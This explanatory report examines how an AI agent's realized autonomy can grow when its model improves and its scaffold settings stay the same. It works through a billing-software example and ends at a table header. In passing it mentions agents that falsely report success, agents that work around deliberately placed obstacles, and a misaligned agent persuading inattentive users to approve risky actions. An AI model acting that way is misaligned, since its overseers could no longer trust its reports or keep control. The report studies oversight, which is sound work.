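# How AI agents become more autonomous when the model improves and no setting changes

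## What an AI agent is made of and where a human steps in

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools and runs in a loop, so that it can act towards a goal instead of only answering a question. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The tools let it use that text to open files, run programs, search the web or send messages. Programmers were the first to adopt agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls customers' agents made through the company's public interface.

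How independently an agent works depends on both the model and the software around it. The software determines when a person must step in, and the model's performance determines how often a person is needed beyond that. A firm can therefore put a better model into the same software and find that the agent finishes longer tasks and calls on people less, even though nobody decided to make it more independent.

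### The model, the scaffold and the loop

The scaffold is everything in an agent apart from the model: the loop, the tools, the prompts, the memory, the permissions and the stopping rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" only for the added tools, memory and services, and calls the part that runs the loop the "harness". This report uses "scaffold" for both, because a firm can change the model without changing either. The paper does not count a system without a loop as an agent, because the loop lets a system try something, observe the outcome and try something else.

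Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, describes the cycle in detail. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the history of the session so far. The model returns text, a request to use a tool, or both. If there is a tool request, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the history and runs the model again. When the model returns text without a tool request, the loop ends and the user receives that text as the answer.

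In the guide's example, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. On the first pass through the loop, or "turn", the model requests a run of the tests, and three fail. On the second, it reads the faulty file and the test file. On the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which all pass. On the fourth, it reports the repair in a sentence. The number of turns wasn't set in advance but depended on how the model went about the job. A larger job can take dozens of tool calls under the same rule, so the length of a run can vary even when the scaffold's code stays the same.

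Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, objects that people commonly evaluate coding agents as models but deploy them as systems, and finds that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. Looking only at the model is therefore a mistake, but so is looking only at the scaffold's settings, because the model helps determine what effect those settings have.

### The settings that govern independence

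An agent's configuration is the recorded settings of its scaffold. It is "unchanged" if those settings stay the same while the model improves. Four kinds of setting usually affect how independently the agent acts.

Tool permissions determine what the agent can access. With Anthropic's kit, a developer can block a tool, let another run without asking for approval, or limit the permission to commands of one kind. The run can continue after a refusal. The model receives the refusal as the result of its request, then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

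Approval rules determine when an agent must get a human's agreement before acting, and they are separate from permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what its coding agent Codex can technically touch, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must stop and ask. Under the usual preset, Codex reads, edits and runs commands inside its working folder without asking, but needs approval to edit anything outside the folder or to use the network. A stricter policy requires approval for every command except a small set known to be safe. Another policy removes the prompts but keeps the sandbox, so an agent can be tightly confined without ever asking a human for approval.

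Limits on turns, time or spending can also stop the agent. In the test-fixing example, a limit of two turns would have stopped it before it edited anything. With no limit, the loop runs until the model finishes. Anthropic considers this fine for a well-defined task but risky for an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase", and it recommends a spending limit for agents in regular service. The kit compares spending with the limit only after a response has arrived, so the bill can exceed the limit.

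Instructions on when to ask are the weakest of the four. They are sentences in a prompt, such as "ask before you alter the database", and unless a permission or approval rule also enforces them, they work only to the extent that the model follows them. When a long session exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once, Anthropic's kit replaces the older part of the history with a summary, which may leave out an instruction from the start of the session. Anthropic therefore advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the kit sends again with every request.

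Vendors and users often change all these settings, and agents usually become more independent this way. In February 2026, Claude Code still required the user to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start ordinary interactive sessions in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions in the user's place, unless a setting selects otherwise. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Somebody decided on that change, and there is a record of it. The harder case is an agent that becomes more independent without any such decision.

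### Two kinds of touchpoint

A touchpoint is any moment when a human approves, answers, corrects, interrupts or takes over. Checks by the second model in auto mode, or by the reviewing agent to which Codex users can redirect approval requests, do not count because no human takes part.

Most touchpoints are either configured or conditional. A configured touchpoint happens because a rule requires it, however well the agent performs, just as a new clerk might need a manager's signature on every refund. For an agent, the usual one is a human's approval of each change before it enters the main version of a program. A conditional touchpoint happens only if the model gets stuck, fails visibly or asks, as when the clerk can't find a customer's account and goes to the manager.

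OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends human intervention on two occasions. The first is a high-risk action, such as cancelling a customer's order or authorizing a large refund. A rule that sends every large refund to a human creates configured touchpoints. The second is repeated failure. The developer sets a limit on attempts, and if the agent exceeds it, the scaffold hands the task to a person. This touchpoint is conditional, even though the developer chose the limit, because an agent that succeeds at the first attempt never triggers the rule. A fair way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the person would still have appeared if the work had gone perfectly.

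Conditional touchpoints are fairly well documented for one product, Claude Code. Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped to consult its user in a sample of half a million completed turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by requesting diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarifying vague instructions (13%), asking for missing passwords or access rights (12%), and seeking confirmation before acting (11%). When users interrupted the agent, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because a model made the classifications and Anthropic could not check them by reading the sessions.

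Not every case fits this division neatly. In 5% of interruptions, people wanted to change the requirements midway, which has little to do with either a rule or the agent's performance. A fixed rule can also apply more or less often depending on how the agent works. Codex's usual preset always requires approval for network access, but an agent that finds a way to do the job offline never triggers the request. The clearest configured touchpoints are therefore those attached to a step that every task includes.

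### Safety cases and what they assume about people

A safety case, which operators of dangerous machinery have long had to write, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) traces six decades of the practice, notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors, and stresses that a safety case is a shared way of managing safety as well as a document. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes that definition, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

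*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models write such arguments too, and that both companies and governments use them. Its definition requires the system to be safe enough "in a given operational context", and UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* likewise ties the argument to a particular training or deployment context. An argument that an agent is safe for drafting code that a human then checks therefore does not show that the same agent is safe with access to the company's bank account.

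*Safety Cases Explained* describes building a safety case as breaking the main claim into smaller claims that somebody can verify, gathering evidence for each, and stating the assumptions openly. Some of the smaller claims are about the machine, such as the claim that the agent cannot release software by itself. Others are about the people around it. These include oversight premises, which are claims about what humans will see, understand or be able to stop. Two examples are "A developer understands each change before approving it" and "If the agent misreads its task, somebody will notice before it has gone far."

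An assumption about human oversight can be false even when a human steps in at every required point. Jarmak describes a reviewer looking at a finished change with passing tests and a short list of edits. The tests may have missed the part of the program that matters, and the reviewer may never have seen the agent's riskiest choices. The record of the run may not show whether either happened. The value of the approval therefore depends on what the reviewer could know at the time.

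The support for such premises can also go out of date. UK AISI notes that as models perform better, the evidence needed to trust the safeguards has to change as well, and *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates meant partly for systems whose models are updated while in use. A reassessment trigger is an event or measurement that obliges someone to examine the safety case again, such as an accident, a new permission, a test score above some threshold, or a change in how the agent behaves at work. A trigger does not establish that anything is wrong. If no trigger applies, nobody has to review the safety case, and the old argument remains in force.

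### The billing-software example

The example throughout is an invented firm that sells subscriptions and has its own billing software, which works out what each customer owes and sends the invoices. A coding agent maintains this software. Developers give the agent one task at a time, and it may read the code, edit it and run the tests. Each task ends in one merge, the step that adds the finished change to the main version of the software, and a human must approve that merge. No other setting brings a person in, so the agent otherwise works until it finishes, gets stuck or asks a question.

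Suppose the task is to correct the charges for customers who switch plans mid-month. The agent finds the relevant code, edits it and runs the tests. It may stop to ask whether the firm charges by the day or by the half-month if no file records the answer. It may also hand the task back, with an account of what it tried, if a test keeps failing. These are conditional touchpoints, and a task may have several or none. The developer's approval of the merge is the configured touchpoint, which happens either way.

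The firm has also written a short safety case, in which it argues that the agent is safe for this work because the tests catch wrong totals, nothing goes into the main version without approval, and developers follow the work closely enough to catch a mistaken approach early. The last reason is an oversight premise, which the firm believes because of its experience. With the present model, developers answer the agent's questions and sort out its failures during most tasks, so they know roughly what it is doing.

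Then a better model comes out, and the firm switches to it, keeping every other setting the same, including the wording of the prompts. In kits such as Anthropic's, the model is an option alongside the permissions and limits, so one could call the switch a configuration change, but the rules about what the agent may do and when a human must approve stay the same. The agent's permitted autonomy, meaning how independently the firm authorizes it to act, is therefore unchanged, but its realized autonomy, meaning how independently it in fact acts, may change. How can realized autonomy rise when nobody has changed the rules? And if it does, what should prompt the firm, or anyone else who relies on its safety case, to reassess the agent?

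## Capability, permitted autonomy and realized autonomy

The billing firm's question sounds paradoxical because "autonomy" can mean what an agent is able to do alone, what its operator lets it do alone, or what it does alone on an ordinary working day. These can easily differ, so each needs its own name.

Capability is what the agent can do when tested, whatever its permissions. Testers measure it by setting tasks and counting the successes. Permitted autonomy is what the operator authorizes, and anyone can determine it from the configuration and the firm's written rules without running the agent. Realized autonomy is the autonomy the agent exercises in use. Only a record of real work can show it, and that record must cover what people did as well as what the agent did.

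Any one of the three can change while the other two stay the same. If the new model is far better at writing compilers, which the billing firm never needs, only capability rises. If the firm gives the agent network access that no billing task requires, permitted autonomy rises but the agent works as before. Its capability is also unchanged, because a test with the network switched on would have given the same result before the firm granted access. If the developers get used to the agent and stop interrupting it, realized autonomy rises with the same model and the same rules.

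More often, two of them change together. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) kept the model fixed and varied how many times an agent could fail before it had to ask a human. When the task was to craft a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the human share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, the success rate fell sharply, although on an easier task it stayed at 100% until the limit passed five. Realized autonomy rose here because a rule was loosened, not because capability changed as it does in the billing firm.

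### Three accounts of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as the developer's choice. They define it as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and name five levels after the user's role. To show that the choice does not depend on capability, they imagine that one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, is asked at every level to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the research and calls on the agent for summaries or search terms. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, divides the work with it and can take over any part. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who can comment and request changes but may have no way to take direct control. At level 4, the user is an approver,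 whom the agent contacts only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer with an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

On this definition, a better model under the same permissions is exactly as autonomous as the old one, because nobody has redesigned anything. That is right about permitted autonomy, and it usefully makes somebody responsible for the level. But level 4 leaves open how often an agent runs into obstacles. An agent with a weak model may do so repeatedly in one afternoon, and one with a strong model perhaps once a week.

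The test that Feng and colleagues propose fits their definition poorly, because they define permitted autonomy while the test comes closer to measuring capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass mark. If it falls short, the tester allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes, and the least help it needed determines its level. A stronger model in the same scaffold will tend to pass with less help, so the test would assign a higher level to a design that nobody had altered. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, so this is more a tension than a contradiction. They also propose that a third party certify the highest level at which an agent may run, and that the developer renew the certificate after any change of model, prompts or tools.

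*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes from ExxonMobil, where someone has to approve or refuse particular systems. It gives each system two grades. The capability grade runs from C1, roughly a tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system able to run an entire operation. The allowed autonomy grade runs from A1, where a human does the work and calls on the agent for single steps, to A5, where humans only set policy. The capability grade caps the allowed autonomy grade, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. Risk, reversibility and accountability then determine how far below that cap the system should operate.

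They describe two systems that the company runs below the bound. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. Its component agents are each C3, but together they can pursue a goal through several stages, which makes the whole system C4. It runs at A3, under supervision, because an ungoverned repair can corrupt other data that depend on the result. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, only giving advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

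The two grades describe half of what happens at the billing firm, where the agent might move from C3 to C4 while staying at A3. They don't record how often people actually step in. A3 is informally called "eyes on", but the grade is still A3 if the developers have stopped watching because the agent no longer gives them any reason to look. The upper bound is better read as a rule of prudence than as a fact about agents, since a careless firm can authorize a weak agent to act alone. The bound also presumably depends on the task, because Zheng and colleagues allow that a less capable system may have greater freedom within a narrow scope.

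In its February 2026 study of agents in use, Anthropic calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment". It depends on whether the model continues or stops to ask a question, whether the user watches it work, and whether the product requires approval. This is realized autonomy, the only one of the three accounts under which the billing agent becomes more autonomous after the switch.

Because the definition is so broad, knowing that realized autonomy has gone up is not enough to identify which of the three contributors was responsible, or whether the operator had authorized the increase. Anthropic offers the definition informally and does not always keep to it. The study describes users as "granting" Claude more autonomy in the same sentence in which it reports that they need to intervene less often, but users who intervene less because less goes wrong have not granted Claude any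 more autonomy.

Other writers treat autonomy as a capacity, which brings it close to capability. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, understand it as the capacity to act without external direction or control, so a better model may be more autonomous even before it is deployed. But their six levels of autonomy, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars, describe how closely the people in charge must supervise the system, which depends partly on what they permit it to do. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition even of "agent", so ordinary usage will not settle whether autonomy means capacity or permission.

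### Four test cases

Two agents with identical permissions have the same permitted autonomy, even if one stops for help every ten minutes and the other works all day. Their realized autonomy differs, unless the first gets through a day's work in its ten minutes. The first agent's model is not necessarily weaker, because equally capable models may differ in how readily they ask for help. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. An agent may therefore ask few questions because it is skilled or because it is reckless.

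Suppose a supervisor must approve every action and approves each one without reading it. Permitted autonomy is about as low as it can be, and every approval counts as a touchpoint because a human gives it, but the agent does what it would have done with no supervisor. Its realized autonomy is high if independence means that human judgment doesn't affect what happens, which seems the right meaning for a question about oversight. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an open problem for level 4 agents. They also worry that an agent whose objectives conflict with the user's could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Neither their levels nor the two grades of Zheng and colleagues would change when the supervisor stopped reading. Anthropic's definition covers the case, but applying it would require finding out whether the supervisor reads the actions before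 approving them.

A model that does the same work as its predecessor in half the time, and asks the same questions at the same points, is equally autonomous. Each human answer covers as much work as before, even though the time between questions halves. The extra speed does affect oversight, because a person watching has only half as long to notice a mistake and interrupt.

Realized autonomy is hardest to judge when an agent has wide permissions but always fails, so that permitted autonomy is high and capability is low. If the agent fails visibly and hands each task back, people are constantly involved and its realized autonomy is low. If it keeps working for a day and then wrongly reports success, it has acted without supervision but accomplished nothing. The firm gets no independent work out of the agent but still risks whatever it breaks along the way. A single number can't show both how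 much the agent did unsupervised and whether it succeeded, so a measure of realized autonomy needs a record of success beside it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes two measures of autonomy. The first counts human interventions on the tasks that an agent completes, so an agent that completes nothing scores zero, the same as one that completes everything unaided. The second avoids this problem by measuring the proportion of all tasks that the agent completes with no more than k interventions each. An agent that completes nothing scores zero for every k, while the score of a competent agent that needs human help rises as k increases. With no limit on k, the second measure becomes the proportion of tasks completed, which is an ordinary measure of capability.

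### How long a robot can be left alone

Robotics researchers faced a version of this problem two decades ago, when they wanted one person to control several robots. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect tolerance. A robot becomes less effective when its user turns away, because it reaches an obstacle or drifts off course. Its neglect time is how long it stays above a minimum acceptable level of effectiveness without attention.

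Let NT be the neglect time and IE the interaction effort, roughly the time that the user must spend to get the robot going again. The share of the user's attention that one robot demands is then

IE / (IE + NT),

and fan-out, the number of robots that one person can run at once, is the inverse:

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE = 1 + NT / IE.

If a robot needs three minutes of attention and can then work unattended for nine, it takes up a quarter of the user's time, so the user can run four robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, explain the "one plus" in the formula by noting that the user can serve three other robots while the first runs unattended. They stress that this is an upper bound, for identical robots whose work does not depend on one another. They also define neglect tolerance as the pair of neglect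 time and interaction time, both of which depend on the chosen standard of performance. The same robot has a shorter neglect time when its user insists on better work, which is a reason not to describe an agent's autonomy as a fixed quantity.

An experiment by Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, closely resembles the billing firm's situation. They built three types of simulated robot with the same controls and had people use them to search mazes. The simplest type stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off obstacles and tried to keep going, and the most capable planned a path around obstacles within range of its sensors. Eight participants competed for prize money over eight races, with 18 robots available in each. On average, they kept 1.46 of the simple robots active at once, 2.94 of the bouncing ones and 5.11 of the planners. The estimated effort per interaction did not differ significantly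 between the three types. People gave each robot less attention because the robot had improved, while the interface and the kind of task stayed the same. These were small trials with simulated robots that never crashed, as the researchers point out, so users probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones.

Olsen and Wood had first tried to measure neglect time without users, by placing a robot at random in a maze and timing it until it stopped making progress. The times were consistently too long. In the races, people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and often gave them only short errands because they did not trust them with more. Even in a maze with a few rocks and trees, the robots' capability to run alone differed from their realized autonomy, which is how long people actually left them alone.

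The analogy has other limits. The original formula suits an operator who attends to robots strictly in turn, and Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that it assumes ideal conditions and ignores false alarms. Neglect time can also grow without saving the user any attention. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that runs for a long time but accepts instructions only in formal logic, so its user spends more time writing them than the robot saves. The limit most relevant to coding agents is that a robot can appear effective while it speeds towards its target into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent that has misread the task can pass test after test, with nothing as obvious as a stationary robot to alert the user.

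### What to measure in a software agent

Clock time per turn, from start to stop, is the nearest equivalent of neglect time and the easiest to collect, but it can make a faster model look less autonomous. The same problem appeared in the robot races. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robot five times as fast, its average active period shrank by about 70%, although it was no less intelligent. Anthropic, which uses clock time in its study, calls it an imperfect proxy because better models may finish sooner and an agent can split work among subagents that run at the same time. A slow or stuck model can also look very independent by this measure.

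The number of actions per prompt is unaffected by the machine's speed, but it varies with users' habits. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of some 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and one from an expert to about twelve. A smaller gap remained after controlling for factors that included model family and kind of work. Experts may be getting more independent work out of the agent, but a firm that saw the number rise with a new model would need to check whether its mix of users had changed before crediting the model. Actions also vary in size, so an agent that edits a hundred files with one script may record fewer actions than one that edits ten files individually.

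The same study estimates who makes the decisions in each session. A model lists the meaningful decisions and attributes each to the user or to Claude, separately for planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). This method works comparatively well when a supervisor approves everything unread, since a careful reader of the record could see that the substance came from the agent. But the results depend on how the model identifies decisions and attributes them. The method also doesn't measure how long the agent works alone. A developer who writes a thorough specification and then leaves for a day has made most of the planning decisions, even though the agent has worked alone all day.

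Touchpoints per task is the most direct measure of human involvement, but the result depends on which touchpoints one counts. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for chemistry, suggests dividing the number of mandatory human gates by the number of consequential decisions in a workflow. Two gates among ten decisions give a rate of 0.2. This rate excludes the questions an agent asks because it is stuck, so a better model could stop asking them without changing the rate. In effect, the formula measures permitted autonomy. A full count of touchpoints would include those questions, but it would count an unread approval the same as a careful one, and a ten-minute task the same as a week-long one. If developers respond to a better model by assigning larger tasks, touchpoints per task may hold steady while each human intervention covers far more work.

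The remaining measure is the amount of work in each unattended stretch, expressed in the hours a skilled human would need for it. Suppose a billing task would take a developer six hours. An agent that stops twice to ask a question and then submits its change for approval has worked in three stretches, averaging two hours each. If it stops only for approval, it has worked in one stretch of six hours. Doubling the model's speed changes neither figure, while larger tasks with the same number of stops raise both, as they should. The non-profit METR uses a similar unit to test capability. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. However, a time horizon comes from tests without human interaction, so it doesn't measure where people step in during real work.

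This measure's chief weakness is that somebody must estimate the human hours, usually for work that no human did. Jobs such as renaming thousands of files consistently would inflate the figure, because they would take a person all day but are trivial for a machine. Failed work needs separate treatment, and empty approvals still split a long stretch into short ones. At the billing firm, the merge approval also prevents any stretch from being longer than the task, so once the agent has stopped asking questions, its stretches can grow only if developers give it bigger tasks.

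## How a better model reduces human involvement under the same settings

At the billing firm, the merge approval happens once per task with any model. The other touchpoints depend on how the agent's work goes, so a better model can remove some of them. It may make fewer mistakes, fix more of them alone, ask fewer questions, keep going where its predecessor gave up, or fit more work inside the same limits. Developers may then give it bigger jobs. Some of these changes come from skill and some don't, but both kinds can produce the same count of touchpoints.

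### Failures, repairs and questions

Most simply, a better model reduces human involvement because the agent fails less often in ways that somebody has to fix. When the old model cannot get the tests for mid-month plan changes to pass, it hands the task back and a developer takes over. If the new model gets them to pass, no developer has to step in. *Failure as a Process* (2026) compared seven models in each of three coding scaffolds. In one scaffold, the weakest model passed 29% of the tasks and the strongest passed 43%, so replacing the weakest with the strongest would reduce failures from 71 to 57 per hundred tasks without changing the scaffold. However, these were rival models rather than successive versions of one, and the scaffold also affected the results. GPT-5 passed 34% of the tasks in one scaffold and 45% in another.

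Other mistakes never reach a person because the model notices and repairs them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizon, compared a sample of failed runs by an early GPT-4 model with runs by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting to mistakes, while the earlier one tended to repeat the action that had just failed. Both still struggled in messier settings without clear feedback.

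*Wink* (2026) tested the link between recovery and human involvement more directly by adding a system that automatically corrects coding agents when they misbehave. Engineers whose agents had the system intervened 4.2% less often per session than a control group. The effect is small and came from changing the scaffold, but it suggests that people step in less when an agent recovers by itself.

How well a model recovers from errors also depends on the scaffold, which the firm leaves unchanged. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and file reading. On the harder questions, models recovered from mid-run errors more often in the two scaffolds with a separate planning stage than in the basic loop. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points across scaffolds once Starace excluded runs spoiled by a software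 defect. The basic loop also had somewhat different tools, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Still, two firms that install the same new model in different scaffolds may see quite different drops in how often people have to rescue the agent.

A drop in the number of questions is harder to interpret, because the developers get one fewer question whether the model finds the answer or guesses. A better model might find out whether the billing firm charges by the day or by the half-month from an old invoice that the previous model never opened, or it might just use the daily rate without checking.

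Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models tasks with some of the information removed, and the same tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. An agent could complete some of these tasks without the missing information, so not asking was not always a mistake. But a firm that switched from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Flash would stop getting these questions, whether or not the work improved.

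The same researchers found that, on one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 if the agent never learned the goal and 0.78 if it learned it a tenth of the way through. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. An agent that misreads its goal and doesn't ask early will therefore usually finish the wrong job. Asking about everything doesn't solve the problem, because unnecessary questions have their own drawbacks. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that, in software tasks, they waste the user's effort and add irrelevant material to the agent's context. So asking fewer questions can be an improvement if the agent still asks the ones that matter.

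### Persistence at obstacles

An obstacle leads to human involvement only if the model stops there. Suppose the billing agent's test database is offline. The old model reports this and waits for a developer, while the new one builds a small copy of the database from files in the project and continues with the same permissions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how Claude fixed a problem with a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would ordinarily have taken two or three days. Persistence mattered as well as skill, because a model that gave up early would have needed the engineer's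 help again.

An agent's persistence can change while the model stays the same. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at different levels of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much work the model puts into a task. Going from low to extra-high effort raised the average number of actions per task from 31.3 to 54.4. Much of the increase came from exploring and reading, and the share of runs in which the agent inspected its work after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. An agent that checks its own work will presumably send back fewer botched changes.

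The same effort setting can produce different amounts of effort in different models. At "high" in one common scaffold, Opus 4.8 averaged 33.2 actions on a shared set of tasks, and its successor, Opus 5, averaged 47.6. A firm that upgrades the model and leaves the setting at "high" could get an agent that keeps trying considerably longer.

Reduced human involvement also has drawbacks. The agent's copy of the database may lack the unusual customer records that cause the billing fault, so its tests can pass without showing that the fault is fixed. A persistent agent may also work around an obstacle that someone put there deliberately.

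### Separating skill from persistence and silence

A little notation helps to keep these apart. Suppose problems arise at a rate p per hour of work, and the agent resolves a share s of them unaided. It then needs help at the rate

r = p(1 − s).

People learn about only some of those unresolved problems, either because the agent asks for help or because it visibly fails. If that share is a, people step in at the rate a × r.

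Greater competence lowers p, since fewer problems arise, and raises s. Greater persistence can also raise s, but only for problems that more attempts can solve. For other problems, it delays asking for help or leads to an unreported workaround, which lowers a. A weaker tendency to ask lowers a without resolving any more problems. Developers who count their own interruptions observe only the product a × r, so they cannot tell from the count which part has changed.

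Giving both models tasks with a known fact missing could show whether the newer one asks less because it is more competent or merely because it is less inclined to ask. In half of the tasks, the fact would be somewhere in the project's files, and in the other half it would be nowhere. A more competent model should stop asking in the first half and keep asking in the second, while one that is merely less inclined to ask will stop in both.

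When a firm changes models, its agent can start working differently while its success rate stays the same, so ordinary capability scores won't reveal the change. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents. The agents in each pair shared a scaffold, and their success rates were within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of how the agents worked, such as the number of actions or how often they ran tests. When the researchers split a single agent's runs in two, the halves differed this much only 6.4% of the time.

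### Limits that stay the same while their effect changes

How much work an agent can do within a limit on turns or spending depends on the model. On the tasks that Badertdinov and Golubev used to compare successive releases, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. If each action takes one turn, a 50-turn limit allows about two such tasks with the older model and almost four with the newer. Part of the reduction presumably comes from doing more in each action, since newer GPT models make most of their edits through short scripts. With a spending limit, the amount of work also depends on each model's prices.

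The Claude figures show that this does not always hold. Average actions fell from 47.2 in Opus 4.6 to 33.2 in Opus 4.8, then rose to 47.6 in Opus 5. Under a limit of 40 actions, a typical Opus 4.8 run would finish but a typical Opus 5 run would not, so people would have to step in more often with the newest model.

Some limits have never mattered because the old model always stopped before reaching them. Suppose the billing firm set the maximum number of turns to 300, and the old model always finished or got stuck within 60. If the new model can usefully work for 250 turns, the firm now depends on a limit that nobody chose carefully. If the field is blank, the old model's weakness kept runs short, and the upgrade removes that weakness. Testers face a similar problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes checking, after each evaluation, whether the model had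 a large enough budget of tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

### Bigger tasks

People choose which tasks to give an agent, and most configurations have no setting for the size of a task. After a month of good results on small corrections, a developer at the billing firm might ask the agent to rewrite the code that handles all plan changes. The agent would then make many more choices between the developer's request and the merge approval, even though nobody has loosened a permission.

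Anthropic reports that its own engineers can now give Claude an underspecified problem, stating the goal but not the method. Someone who used to specify each step, and check the result before specifying the next, no longer steps in at each of those points, which no setting ever required them to do. This is the only mechanism that requires people to change their behavior, and they can do so individually, without discussing it as a group.

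### Effects in the other direction

A better model can also involve people more often. It may detect an ambiguity that the old model missed, or report that it cannot verify a result that the old model would have marked correct. This raises the share a in the notation above. If a rises enough, touchpoints increase even while r falls, and the firm benefits from the extra interruptions.

Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's study of agents in use. This comparison is between tasks, not models, and Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may be unnecessary or may come from features of the product. It still suggests that if developers give a better model harder work, the additional questions will partly offset the earlier reduction.

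Needing fewer interventions does not necessarily mean less human work. In a note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) argues that an AI needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. If an agent calls a developer once after a day of changes, the developer has more to read at once than if it had called every hour.

### The time horizon and the constant-hazard model

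Estimating how much these effects could add up to requires a measure of how far an agent gets before it runs into trouble. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate, normally 50%. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A four-hour horizon refers to four hours of human work, and the agent would usually run for much less time than that, because agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

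Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has already come. The rate of failure, which statisticians call the hazard, is then constant. If it is r per hour, one can cut a task of t hours into n equal slices, each with a chance of about rt/n of going wrong. The chance of getting through all of them is

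(1 − rt/n)ⁿ,

which approaches exp(−rt) as the slices get thinner. Setting this equal to one half gives the 50% horizon:

exp(−rH) = 1/2, so H = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r.

H works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. For an 80% success rate, tasks must be about a third as long as for 50%. Ord thought this pattern suggested that long tasks are chains of smaller ones, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents at that time were not very good at recovering from their errors.

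On a benchmark the first fatal error ends the attempt. At the billing firm a developer sorts the problem out and the agent carries on. If the agent then needs help at the same rate r as before, and every need for help reaches a person, a task of T hours brings on average

rT = T ln 2 / H

conditional touchpoints. The chance of getting through without any is exp(−rT), which is one half multiplied by itself T/H times.

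### The billing example in numbers

Suppose a typical billing task would take a skilled developer four hours, and the firm requires one approval, at the merge. The old model has a horizon of one hour on this work, so a task involves 4 × 0.693 = 2.77 conditional touchpoints. The approval raises the total to 3.77, an average of one touchpoint per 1.06 hours of work. The new model has a horizon of four hours.

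| Horizon (hours) | Task (hours) | Chance of needing no help | Conditional touchpoints | All touchpoints | Hours of work per touchpoint |
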